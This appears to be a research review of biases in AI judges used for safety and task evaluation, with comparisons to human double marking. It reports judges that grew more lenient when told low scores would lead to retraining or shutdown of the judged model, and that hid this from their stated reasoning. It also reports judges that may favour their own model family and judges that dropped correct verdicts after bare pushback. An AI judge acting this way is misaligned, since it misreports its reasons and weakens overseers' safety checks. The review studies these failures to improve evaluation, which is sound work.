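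GPT-4o preferred the first explanation 72% of the time when that explanation was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, but only 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. It also favored texts attributed to experts over those from unknown sources, by 62% to 44%. Gemini's preference for explanations with newer dates was about half as strong. Both models explained their choices by citing qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never mentioned the labels.

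A date can be evidence, since an explanation from 1950 is more likely to be outdated. This fits the finding that dates mattered more for explanations than for stories. But the judges were given both texts, and a judge's stated reasons should include the date if it was relevant to the judgment. Some of the other differences were only four or five percentage points, which could be chance with 100 pairs.

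A judge may favor certain authors even when their work is unlabeled. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI safety evaluations, warns of a conflict of interest when a model judges a version of itself or a close relative. Brown and colleagues suspected a similar bias when Sonnet gave up fewer correct verdicts than Opus on two sets of records that Sonnet had produced. But Sonnet also gave up fewer on the other three sets, so it may have been generally harder to sway.

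*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges' safety verdicts change when they are told the consequences for the model being judged. Three models labeled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, sometimes after reading a sentence that low scores would lead to the retraining or permanent shutdown of the model that wrote them, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. In one comparison, a DeepSeek judge called 33% of subtly harmful responses unsafe without such a sentence and 23% when it read that high-scoring models would reach millions of users. A keyword search found no mention of these consequences in that judge's written reasoning.

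The effect was less consistent than this example suggests. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the judges became more lenient in 30 of 36 comparisons. On another collection, WildGuard, they became more lenient in 16 and stricter in 13.

A judge's belief about whether a response was harmful should not depend on what happens to the model afterwards, because that is not evidence about the response. The judge's label could reasonably depend on it, because choosing a label is a decision. If "unsafe" might lead to a shutdown, a false alarm does more harm, so the judge could demand stronger proof. By the same reasoning, the judge should be stricter when the model is about to reach millions of people, because missing a danger would then do more harm. On HarmBench, the judges were mostly more lenient in both cases, so sensibly weighing these harms doesn't explain their behavior.

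Gupta and colleagues tested judges' safety verdicts on single responses, while Brown and colleagues tested judges' verdicts on whether agents had completed ordinary tasks. Nobody appears to have published a test in which judges with tools examine records of possible sabotage or deception while they can see a false earlier verdict.

### When someone argues back

A judge may also have to respond to new arguments after giving its verdict. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each model an argument from another model for a different answer. The model's first answer was right in about half of the cases.

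Seven of the eight models were more likely to accept the same argument when it came as a user's reply than when they saw both answers side by side. GPT-4.1 switched its answer in 36% of cases after a reply, but chose the other answer in 27% of cases when it saw the two together. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 86% and 57%.

The models changed their answers more often when given reasons. When the replies were formal, they switched in 24% of cases if the reply gave only an answer and in 56% if it included a full argument. But a blunt assertion that the answer "should be" a particular option, with no reasons, changed their answer in 84.5% of cases. After this assertion, they abandoned 93% of their wrong answers but also 76% of their correct ones. A developer who disputes a judge's verdict in the same conversation may therefore get it changed whether or not it was right.

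### Second examiners

Exam boards face a similar problem when a second examiner marks a paper. In *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (Murphy, 1979), two senior examiners re-marked 200 papers, half with the first examiner's marks and comments still on them and half with these removed. Removing them considerably changed how closely the marks agreed.

*Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* reports that examiners agree more when the second knows how the first marked the paper. The second examiner may have learned something from the first one's comments, or may simply have been influenced by the marks. *An investigation of targeted double marking for GCSE and GCE*, from England's former exam regulator, QCA, found that a second marking improved consistency very little when the first examiner's annotations were visible. It suggests that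 seeing the annotations may lead the second examiner to give a mark closer to the first.

These studies show why agreement between two judges can mislead. They can't show whether people or language models are more easily swayed, because the first examiners' marks were genuine and probably informative, whereas Kapetanovic and colleagues used random scores.

In the first section's example of overlapping tests, two flags raised the probability of danger from 10% to 40%. Independent tests would have justified 64%. The same figures apply to two LLM judges with the same error rates as those tests if the second judge sees the first's verdict and copies it half the time.

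### Ways to make judges more reliable

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt. For cases where the scores had to stay, Kapetanovic and colleagues tried instructing GPT-4.1 to reason step by step or warning it to disregard them. Neither addition helped on the one summary they tested. The summary's score dropped by 0.43 points without either addition, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning.

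The warning worked better on the campaign items. False labels had lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by eight percentage points on the items the classifier had originally got right, but had no measurable effect with the warning. Step-by-step reasoning brought no clear improvement. A developer therefore can't assume that an instruction that works for labels will also work for scores.

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. The best was a single line telling the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. With this line, false notes overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%, but true notes also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%. When the judge was instead required to cite evidence for each point, false notes still overturned 16% of correct verdicts.

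Brown and colleagues object that such instructions discard useful corrections along with the errors, but on their own figures the instructions still seem worthwhile. If a judge starts with 75 correct verdicts out of 100, opposing notes turn 13.5 correct verdicts wrong and fix 7.5 wrong ones without the instruction, a net loss of six. With the instruction, the judge loses 3.75 correct verdicts and gains three, a net loss of less than one. Ignoring earlier reviewers would do more harm where they are usually right.

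Rewording the earlier information can also help. In another test, Sonnet marked which types of error a failed record contained. It marked 65% of the types it had otherwise left out when a note asserted that every type was present, but only 22% when a note asked it to verify the same list. Nobody knew the correct answers, so some of the extra marks may have been right. A reviewer with a suspicion can still phrase it as something to check. For disputes over a verdict, Kim and Khashabi suggest starting a new session and having the model compare both answers side by side.

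Some researchers use anchoring deliberately. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes giving the judge a scored example from the same category so that it applies the scale more consistently. However, a badly scored example could shift every later score in the same direction.

Others accept that some bias will remain. The method in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) measures how sensitive a judge is to biases and adds a matching amount of random noise to its scores. The noise stops users from reading meaning into differences that the bias alone could have produced, though it doesn't make any single score more accurate. *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* includes a simpler rule for human examiners, which keeps the original mark unless the second differs by more than a set amount, such as three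 marks. A safety team could likewise ignore small changes in a judge's score, but it would then miss small real ones.

Developers could also use an earlier verdict without letting it influence the judge, by hiding it from the judge and combining the two verdicts afterwards. To combine them, developers need to know how often each source is wrong, and how often both are wrong together, on cases that people have checked. If the judge's flag has a likelihood ratio of 4, the earlier reviewer's all-clear has a ratio of one half and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 2. A 10% chance that the transcript is dangerous then rises to 18%.
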